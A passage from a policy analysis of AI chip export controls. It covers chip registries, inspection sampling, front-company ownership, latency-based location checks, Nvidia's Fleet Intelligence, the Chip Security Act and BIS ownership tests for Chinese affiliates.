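Forgery is a more serious problem for this calculation. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. If inspectors missed half of such fakes, they would need 598 checks instead of 299 to have the same chance of detecting that 1 percent of chips were missing. If they missed all of them, no number of checks would be enough. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that equipment works and to look for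 tampered labels.

Shavit's calculation is more demanding because he wants to catch a forbidden training run, which may use only a small part of an owner's chips. In his scheme, chips would occasionally save traces of the model they were training, which inspectors would look for. He assumes a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

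### When the chips are there but the name is wrong

Inspections of this kind find missing chips but not false owners. Suppose a register lists 20,000 H100s in Singapore under five local companies, each with 4,000 chips and a different Singaporean parent. Every chip is where the register lists it, but one Chinese company controls all five companies through people who hold the shares on its behalf.

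Inspectors could check 299 of these chips or all 20,000, and every serial number would match, because no chips are missing. The register would list no chips under the Chinese company, although that company controls all 20,000. If the law required any group with more than 5,000 chips to report to a regulator, none of the five companies would appear to qualify.

To find a false name on the register, investigators have to sample the companies and look into who is behind them. If 2 percent of the companies were fronts, investigators would need to examine 149 of them for a 95 percent chance of including at least one front. That assumes they recognise a front when they see it, and tracing a company's ownership takes far longer than reading a serial number. Picking chips at random and investigating their holders would help, because a front with 4,000 chips would be 400 times as likely to come up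 as a company with ten.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters use specialised services to search company filings for links to restricted organisations. They rate such checks as only moderately effective. Because the checks take place before export, they would miss later changes in a company's ownership. The definition of ownership or control also depends on which law applies.

### The rule that already applies at the foundry

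US law doesn't require anyone to register a new AI chip. The nearest rule is the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. It was a response to customers who lie about what they are ordering.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In the preamble to the rule, BIS (2025) explained that this guidance fell short because chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control limits, and a customer could order a chip just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts also forbade the foundry to examine the design. BIS therefore based the new presumption on facts that are easier to verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing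 process it is using and can confirm the finished product's transistor count with the packager.

The rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption. First, the chip could come from an approved designer, a company that US agencies had vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon. Second, the designer could be "authorised", a temporary status for companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, and no ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Third, one of 24 approved packaging companies could attest that the finished product had few enough transistors.

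Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on their authorised designers. For each designer, they must give the name and address, a completed vetting form, and the name, model number and quantity of each controlled product they sold to that designer. These reports somewhat resemble the start of a registry entry, but they give product quantities without identifying individual chips, and no one has to report where the chips went next.

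Foundries also don't have to file these reports for approved designers. Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, which design most of the AI chips outside China, are all approved. The reports are meant to give BIS a view of companies it knows less about, so they can't be used to count the world's AI chips.

BIS always intended authorised status to expire. Under the 2025 rule, a designer that wanted to keep it after 13 April 2026 had to apply for approval, and its status would then end 180 days after it applied. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) later moved the April date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications.

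The November 2026 rule tightened the controls on chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised. Foundries and packagers now need a licence to send certain advanced chips from these designers anywhere in the world, and they have fewer ways to show that such a designer's chip falls outside the controls. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining ways depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Holland & Knight gives the example of Israeli designers, which cannot become authorised because Israel is not in an eligible group of countries, so those without approval faced immediate disruption.

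These changes make it harder to get chips made through a front company, as Huawei allegedly did at TSMC. But they don't give BIS any more information about a chip made for Nvidia after it leaves the factory.

### Objections to a registry

It is unclear whether BIS could run a chip registry. Avellar and Grunewald describe an agency with a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would be enough. US embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff to handle returned chips. The inspections themselves could require little staff time, however. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year, one inspector could complete 299 checks in about four months. BIS could start with a few countries where it thinks diversion is likely (Avellar and Grunewald suggest Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia) and leave some of the work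 to accredited private auditors. Getting thousands of resellers and data centres to file accurate reports would probably cost more than the inspections, and there seems to be no good public estimate of that cost.

Companies may worry more about trade secrets. A registry would reveal how many chips a company was buying and where it was about to expand, which is information useful to competitors. The registry would not have to record what the chips were computing, and the US government already keeps export filings confidential for commercial reasons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting the registry to types or quantities of chips that raise few personal privacy questions. Shavit would exempt the small number of data-centre chips that individuals buy. This exemption would need a low limit to keep smugglers from buying chips as individuals.

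Someone could also steal the register, which would show thieves, spies and saboteurs where the world's AI chips are. Epoch AI's database of large data centres already makes part of this information public, so a theft would mainly expose smaller sites and the names of companies that prefer to stay unknown. An intruder who could edit the register might do more damage by deleting records of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls for a tamper-resistant database, which would help against intruders but not against a chip holder who files a false report.

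Convergence Analysis expected US allies to resist a system that let the US government track property moving between two companies on their territory. It also argued that a registry would do little harm to innovation because it restricts nothing by itself. But it acknowledged that a registry would make limits on computing power easier to impose later, so this argument will not reassure companies that fear those limits.

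Chips already sold would be harder to register. Shavit noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use and that governments might not even be able to find some of them. The total is now far larger, but the five American hyperscalers own most of it, so a registry could cover most chips by getting those five companies to declare theirs. Smugglers and their customers would not declare theirs, and CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

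Shavit responds that old chips matter less as new ones get faster. Until then, the number of unrecorded chips determines how large a training run must be for a verifier to be sure of detecting it. That threshold may be uncomfortably high. Even 10,000 smuggled H100s, in one cluster running at 40 percent of peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about ten months.

Chips made in China would also be missing from an American registry. BIS has no practical way to make Huawei report its production, and the argument about secret factories doesn't help, because China's chip factories are not secret. The omission is tolerable for export controls, since the purpose is to follow chips that depend on American technology. It would be a much bigger problem for a registry meant to show how much computing power China has, and the problem would grow as Chinese factories made more and better chips.

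## Verifying which country a chip is in

A registry shows only the location that a chip's holder reported, so someone still has to check it. For export controls, knowing the country is often enough. A chip on a network can provide evidence of which country it is in without a visit, because the time it takes to answer a message limits how far it can be from the sender. In December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of check on exported AI chips, though not necessarily one based on response time.

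### How reply time limits distance

The verifier first sets up a landmark, a trusted server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends the result back. The landmark checks the signature against its records, which proves that this particular chip answered. Nobody could have prepared the answer in advance, because the number was new. The landmark also measures how long the reply took.

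Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is therefore within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 kilometres. But the verifier can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it is sure the chip can't sign faster.

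Delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so the verifier can send many challenges and use the fastest reply. One fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is much weaker evidence that it is far away, since a nearby chip could be on a congested network.

The table shows what different reply times would establish with a landmark in Singapore.

| Fastest reply | Greatest distance | Where the chip could be |
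|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | Singapore, nearby parts of Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Much of Southeast Asia, but not mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Most of Southeast Asia or southern China |

Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out the chip being in mainland China. This holds even if part of the signal's route is faster than fibre, because at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, the signal could travel at most 1,500 kilometres each way in that time.

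The same reply can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia, because the Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centres, is just across a narrow strait. A signal could travel to a data centre 20 kilometres away in Johor and back in 0.2 milliseconds, so the reply time at the Singapore landmark would not distinguish it from a data centre in Singapore. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur would work better for chips near that city, because a reply within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 kilometres, where all the land is Malaysian.

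Borders with China matter more for export controls. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need to receive a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds, including signing time, to prove that a chip was not in China. A landmark inside the data centre would make this easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips, notes that the measurement can be very precise if the landmark is very close.

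Several landmarks can also narrow down the location, because the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. A verifier can also estimate the actual distances, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that the relationship between delay and distance varies with the route and the traffic on it. As an alternative, the paper describes using past measurements to estimate how likely each area is, given the delays to all the landmarks, and choosing the most likely one. This area could be much smaller than the overlap of the circles, but the chip might not be in it. The method seems better suited to choosing which data centres to inspect than to proving a violation.

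### How well it works in practice

As of December 2026, there appeared to be no public figures for how accurately this method locates AI chips in real data centres. Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary version" has worked on Nvidia H100s. They consider the method highly effective and think it could be ready in about a year. They also cite a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank. It estimated that developing the firmware (the chip's built-in software) would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

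*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave a less optimistic assessment in 2025. It estimated that the method would take two to four years and described its precision as relatively low. It also cast doubt on whether the H100 was secure enough against someone installing older firmware, and concluded that new chips might be necessary. Low precision matters little in a country a thousand kilometres from China, but weak firmware security could be a problem anywhere, because the method depends on the chip's key staying secret.

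Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect against theft and other security breaches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This suggests that tracking large numbers of chips is practical, but Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings, while a government would be checking chips whose owners might want to mislead it.

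Such an owner might interfere with the network or try to compromise the chip's key or the landmark. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a particular site, so that the verifier knows what reply to expect. Better physical protection for the key would also help.

None of these checks work on a chip that is switched off. A smuggler could divert new chips from a warehouse before anyone installed them, and the landmark would never receive a reply. The verifier would need a registry to know that a reply was missing, and some other way to find out why. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks as a first line of detection and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections.

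### Nvidia's own monitoring software

Nvidia already sells chips with some of the necessary technology, and in December 2025 it introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can report the chips' location. A small program that the customer installs on its servers sends data about the chips' condition and use to an Nvidia cloud service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia estimates a chip's location from these data and from network delays.

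The software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia then required it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States would have to use the software.

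Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company has not given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify location during government audits.

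At the time of the announcement, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, or about 1.4 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China by late 2025. Many of those 7 million are in the United States, where the new requirement does not apply, so full coverage abroad would involve fewer chips than that total.

Fleet Intelligence also provides weaker evidence about older chips. TecnoAndroid reports that the software works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can cryptographically prove the hardware's identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. More than half of the 7 million chips were Hoppers. For those, a US inspector would have to rely more on data from a program that the customer installed and manages.

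### Satellites, inspections and certificates

A GPS receiver can find its position to within a few metres, but the signals are weak indoors, and AI chips would need extra equipment to receive them. The receiver also calculates its own position, so the verifier has to trust what it reports. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed protecting on-chip positioning against false GPS signals as an unsolved research question. A delay check is far less precise, but the landmark measures the delay itself.

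On-site inspections can establish which country a chip is in, even in Johor, and they work for data centres with no outside network connection. The main problem is a shortage of inspectors. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* notes that BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

Video inspections would save inspectors the travel. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. In one, fixed cameras watch the equipment continuously, with each camera in view of another that would record any tampering. In the other, staff walk through the data centre with a camera while an auditor tells them where to go and which servers to open. The auditor might ask them to hold up a code to show the video is live. AI-generated video makes both less trustworthy, and Avellar and Grunewald rate them below physical visits.

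The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. An inspector of AI chips could likewise confirm every chip in a declared data centre without learning about another one across town.

The cheapest method is to ask the operator to certify that it still has all its chips. A large American cloud company that runs its own data centres already needs accurate inventories, has staff on site and risks losing future licences if it lies. A certificate from such a company might be more useful than a delay check, because it could account for every chip, including those in storage. But the company would be reporting on itself, so someone would still need to audit it occasionally.

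### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would let the US Commerce Department choose among these methods. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The original version gave the department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips.

Lawmakers had loosened this by July 2025, when U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to one year and listed four kinds of acceptable "chip security mechanism":

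- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiaries, that all the chips are accounted for;
- delay checks using a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that can establish location "with significant confidence".

The company can certify chips only if it operates them and keeps continuous and secure control of them. For example, Microsoft could certify chips in a Malaysian data centre that its subsidiary runs. A Malaysian cloud company with the same chips could not certify them itself and would need an audit or a technical check. The draft does not define "subsidiary", so it is unclear whether a joint venture half owned by an American company would qualify.

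The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga proposed adding another version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, while the Senate's was stuck (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

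On 4 December, Eastland of Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence package. Her sources described the changes to the Act as minimal. The leaders had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass the package. Huizenga's June version is therefore a useful guide to the law, but some details may differ.

Under that version, Commerce would have 210 days after the bill became law to study possible mechanisms and report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue a final rule. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed rule in late September and the final rule at the end of the year. The rule could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could then require stronger mechanisms after a further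 assessment, but *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that these might not arrive until about four years after the law passed.

Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, also criticises the word "periodic" in the clause on audits. The bill permits surprise inspections but doesn't require them, and much would therefore depend on the final rule.

The duty to report diversion has become weaker. The July 2025 draft required licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Under the June 2026 version, the final rule "may include" a duty to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern. If a company with a licence for Thailand learned that its chips had moved to Indonesia without permission, the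 2025 draft would clearly have required it to report the move. Under the 2026 version, BIS might not require any reports, and even if it did, the requirement might not cover this move.

Both versions of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would provide a legal basis for much of the registry that researchers have proposed. The 2025 draft let Commerce demand the necessary information from licence holders. The June 2026 version strengthens this power by extending it to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically securing the chips. However, Commerce would not have to keep the record, and the bill's requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

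The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need about ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It also estimates that the bill's new mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. That figure covers companies that would have to provide information but don't need export licences. It leaves out the cost of meeting new licence conditions, so it isn't an estimate of what chip tracking would cost the industry.

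### The dispute over backdoors

The strongest opposition has come from people who fear a location check would become a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to access or control a chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that adding them would help hackers and hostile governments.

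American proposals had given people some reason to worry that chips would be controlled as well as tracked. In 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

Verifying a chip's location does not require a kill switch. When a chip signs a random number, its reply shows roughly how far it is from the landmark but does not let the landmark switch it off. Jacobs makes the same distinction for Nvidia's software, which is open source and cannot disable a chip.

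Foreign buyers may still wonder what a later US government would demand. Huizenga's June text states that the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that restricts where a chip can operate. CSIS reads an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable chips without due process, but the June wording does not prohibit them, and it leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact.

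Critics also argue that a location check could create security flaws even if nobody intended it as a backdoor. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that flaws in required location technology could spread to the systems that American and allied customers build on the chips. The concern is reasonable because one firmware mistake could affect millions of chips.

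The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the bill, replies that chips already send out extensive data, such as temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. That argument works well for data centres that already share such data, but poorly for one that deliberately has no outside connection. The bill would let Commerce accept physical audits there, so the security objection is much stronger against a rule requiring delay checks on every chip than against the bill itself.

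The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

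Nvidia has decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is fairer to say that tracking is untested, at least against owners who are trying to cheat. But the Center for AI Safety objects that trade associations want proof at global scale before the law takes effect, which nobody can provide without deploying the system globally. Commerce could start in a few high-risk countries, since the June text allows requirements to vary by region.

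Even a perfectly secure check would pose a problem for Chinese authorities, because it could tell the US government where Chinese companies keep their computing power. The June text covers exports to any foreign country, which would include chips that BIS licenses for China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a more private check, in which the chip measures its distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area. A Chinese buyer would still have to trust that the chip reveals nothing else.

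The effect on sales is hard to predict. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, though it has told investors not to expect any revenue from China. Buyers elsewhere might also choose chips without American tracking, and there seems to be no public estimate of how many would. The June text lets Commerce waive the requirements if they harm American competitiveness and other conditions are met. One of those conditions is that enough competing foreign chips are available without the requirements.

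Supporters think tracking could increase sales. If BIS could check where chips went, it might allow larger exports to countries it now considers risky. Under the June text, Commerce must consider recommending such changes. BIS would first have to trust the checks enough to relax its licences, and the bill does not require it to relax any.

### The right place and the wrong user

A delay check measures the distance to the chip, not to the person using it. Suppose a data centre near Kuala Lumpur holds 10,000 H100s under a valid licence, and every chip responds to a local landmark within a millisecond. Inspectors visit and find all 10,000. The operator then rents them to a company in Shanghai that could not lawfully use them. The chips would still pass both checks, because none has moved.

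If the operator were an American company's subsidiary, its certificate could also be accurate, because it would still control and operate the chips and could account for all of them. The June text requires a mechanism that shows whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, and these chips would still be in Malaysia.

Nvidia has said it will apply Commerce's November 2026 remote-access rule worldwide. But evidence of compliance has to come from data centres' customer records, and even an honest operator may know its customer only as a local company with no obvious connection to Shanghai.

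## Subsidiaries, affiliates and the ultimate parent company

Whether a Malaysian company can lawfully buy advanced AI chips may depend on who owns it, sometimes several companies up the ownership chain. US export law has three ways of deciding this, and they often produce different results for the same company.

### Owners, parents and affiliates

Imagine a company called Johor Compute buys 4,000 AI chips. Its name is on the purchase contract, so it is the legal owner of the chips. A lawyer in Kuala Lumpur is the only shareholder on the company's books, which makes her the legal owner of the shares. But she holds them for a businessman in Shenzhen, who takes the profits and tells her how to vote. He is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company.

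A parent company controls another company, its subsidiary, usually by holding most of its shares. The parent may have a parent of its own, and the company at the top of the chain is the ultimate parent. "Affiliate" is a looser term for any company linked to another by ownership or control, such as another subsidiary of the same parent, and its legal definition varies from law to law. Control is the power to decide what a company does. It normally comes with a majority of the votes, but it can also come from the right to appoint directors, a management contract or the terms of a large loan.

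Johor Compute has no parent company, so it is its own ultimate parent, and its headquarters are in Malaysia. A test based only on parent companies might not connect it with China, even if the exporter knew about the man in Shenzhen.

### Three legal tests

The narrowest test is the "legally distinct" standard, which BIS has long used for the Entity List. When a firm is on the Entity List, the restrictions also cover its branches in the same country, because a branch is part of the same company. They do not cover a subsidiary unless BIS lists it separately. Offices abroad could also fall outside the restrictions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* cites BIS's example of a listed Chinese firm whose sales office in Malaysia was generally not covered.

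This standard is easy to apply, since an exporter mostly has to compare names with a list, but it is easy to get around. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a listed firm could set up a new foreign company and buy through it. BIS then had to find the new company and publish a rule to list it, and the firm could set up another.

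The 50 percent test, which BIS calls the Affiliates Rule, was meant to end this. It extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations own at least half, directly or through other companies, alone or together. BIS borrowed the test from the Treasury Department, which uses it for financial sanctions. The rule has deliberate limits. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* says the rule leaves out American companies, even those that a listed firm mostly owns. Restrictions also pass only from owners to the companies they own, according to Kharon, which sells ownership screening. If BIS lists a subsidiary, its unlisted parent can still buy.

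BIS introduced the ultimate-parent test in November 2023. It requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The test doesn't use the Entity List. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* notes that the 2023 rules set a "presumption of denial" for these licence applications, so BIS would normally refuse them.

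The test is based on where a company has its headquarters rather than where it is incorporated, which matters a great deal for Chinese technology groups. Alibaba's parent company, for example, has its headquarters in Hangzhou but is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a test based on incorporation would classify it as a Cayman Islands company.

The tests also apply to different goods. An Entity List entry can require a licence for everything that US export rules cover, including ordinary office computers. The ultimate-parent test applies to advanced chips and the products that contain them.

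### Working through the 50 percent test

Suppose L, a listed firm headquartered in Shanghai, owns half of company Q, and Q owns half of company R. The Affiliates Rule covers Q because L owns 50 percent of it. It also covers R, because the calculation starts again at each level and Q now counts as a restricted owner.

Two listed firms own 30 percent and 25 percent of a company called T. Neither has a majority, but BIS adds their stakes together:

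30 + 25 = 55 percent,

so the rule covers T. It does not matter whether the two firms cooperate or have even met.

L also owns 49 percent of a company called U, appoints its managers and runs it day to day. The rule does not cover U. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that the exporter has to look into before shipping, but the restrictions don't apply automatically.

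Restarting the calculation at each level has some odd results. L is entitled to only a quarter of R's profits (half of a half), and if R owned half of another company, L's share would be an eighth. The rule would still cover that company. Now suppose L owns 40 percent of a company called N directly, and 49 percent of M, which owns the other 60 percent of N. L's share of N's profits is

0.40 + 0.49 × 0.60 = 69.4 percent.

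But the rule does not cover M, so M's stake in N is not counted. Only L's direct 40 percent counts, so the rule does not cover N either.

Once a company passes the threshold, the strictest terms that apply to any of its restricted owners apply to the whole company, even if that owner's stake is small. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a company owned 45 percent by a firm on BIS's separate list of military end users and 10 percent by a firm on the Entity List. The company would face the broader Entity List restrictions because of the 10 percent owner.

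The table shows how all three tests apply to these companies, assuming that they are outside China and that BIS has not listed any of them by name.

| Company | Legally distinct | 50 percent | Ultimate parent in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary of L | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Q: half L's, half a Singaporean company's | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| R: half Q's, half a Thai company's | Not covered | Covered | Unclear, probably not covered |
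| T: 55 percent held by two listed Chinese firms, 45 percent by a Malaysian founder | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| U: 49 percent L's, and L runs it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if control is enough |
| Wholly owned subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese firm | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The last column takes some interpretation because BIS's May 2026 guidance on the ultimate-parent test does not define "ultimate parent" or "headquartered". The missing definitions hardly matter for a group with one owner at the top, but they make T difficult to classify, since two Chinese firms together hold most of its shares while its largest single shareholder is Malaysian.

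Each of the two broader tests covers companies that the other misses. The 50 percent test can cover joint ventures with no clear parent, while the ultimate-parent test covers the many Chinese companies that BIS has never listed, a group that is very important for AI chips.

### A rule suspended in a trade deal

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025, with immediate effect. On 30 October, the United States and China agreed a trade truce at a summit in Busan, South Korea. The United States would suspend the rule and China would suspend its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The suspension took effect on 10 November, after the rule had been in force for six weeks.

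The suspension arose from a dispute with China, but Egan, Fisch and colleagues note in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that it applied to affiliates of every listed organisation, including those with no connection to China. For example, the rule no longer covered a Dubai company owned by a listed Russian firm, though other restrictions could still apply.

BIS had scheduled the rule to return on 10 November 2026. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last two more months, and on 9 November BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS left the rule unchanged. In early December 2026 the rule was still suspended and was due to return automatically after 10 January unless BIS acted again.

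In the meantime, exporters are back to the "legally distinct" standard for the Entity List, but they can't ignore a subsidiary's connections. According to Kharon, BIS has advised that a sale to an unlisted company would probably break the law if that company was acting as a front or agent for a listed one. This is difficult to prove because BIS has to show what the company was doing for its owner, whereas under the 50 percent test it would only need to show who owned the shares.

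Q's status changed twice in six weeks in 2025, although its shareholders stayed the same, and could change again in January 2027. This is a good reason for chip records to include ownership figures and their dates instead of a "restricted" or "unrestricted" label.

### The subsidiary gap

According to BIS, the ultimate-parent test for AI chips remained in force throughout the trade truce. It is less clear whether exporters obeyed it, because of what happened to another rule.

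In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and limited how many each country could receive. BIS also moved the 2023 ultimate-parent requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of its regulations, making it part of the new worldwide system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Because the older requirement was now among them, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

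The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a year later, in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. It said the 2023 requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered the 2023 requirement. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (BIS, 2026), a follow-up issued on 17 June, confirmed that the guidance also applied to products containing the chips, such as servers.

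Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the gap had been real. He wrote on social media that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale", as Financial Express reports. Nvidia disagreed. A company official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for Nvidia, because the Commerce Department had already told it in a formal letter that it needed a licence for such sales. Trade lawyers also saw the guidance more as a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

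BIS and the lawyers probably have the better argument about the law. Nobody had repealed the 2023 requirement, and the May 2025 announcement concerned the new rule. But McGuire may be right about what happened. BIS acknowledges in the guidance that it had been receiving questions about whether it was enforcing the requirement, so at least some companies were unsure. Nvidia's letter is also weaker evidence than it seems. It explains why Nvidia would not ship to a Chinese subsidiary, but server makers and distributors sell many of Nvidia's chips, and it isn't clear whether they received similar letters.

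The only estimate of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought that year comes from an unnamed person in the semiconductor industry, who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Financial Express credits the estimate to CNBC, while Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) credits it to the South China Morning Post. These look like two reports of the same claim, so they don't confirm each other. Tom's Hardware adds that AI chip shipments to Malaysia had risen by 366 percent, which is consistent with large purchases by Chinese subsidiaries but also with the rapid building of data centres there for other customers.

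Even 200,000 Blackwell chips would provide about as much compute as 500,000 H100s, roughly half of what Epoch AI thinks all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The estimate comes from one anonymous source, which is too little evidence to add it to a national total, but a registry that recorded each buyer's ultimate parent could have shown whether it was right.

The guidance did not require data centres to give up chips they already had. Operators acting within the export rules could continue to use, store and service them until further notice. BIS also pointed exporters to its procedure for voluntarily reporting their own violations, which suggests it thought some of them might have broken the rules.

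### Companies that exist to own chips

Ownership tests work best on ordinary corporate groups, with a parent company at the top and subsidiaries below, but AI companies increasingly get their computing power through more complicated structures.

Investors set up special-purpose companies to hold particular assets and borrow against them. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI was raising about $20 billion through such a company, which would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years. If xAI stopped paying, the investors would still have the chips. The same month, Meta announced a joint venture to own the buildings and power equipment of a data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of the venture, and Meta kept 20 percent and agreed to lease the site.

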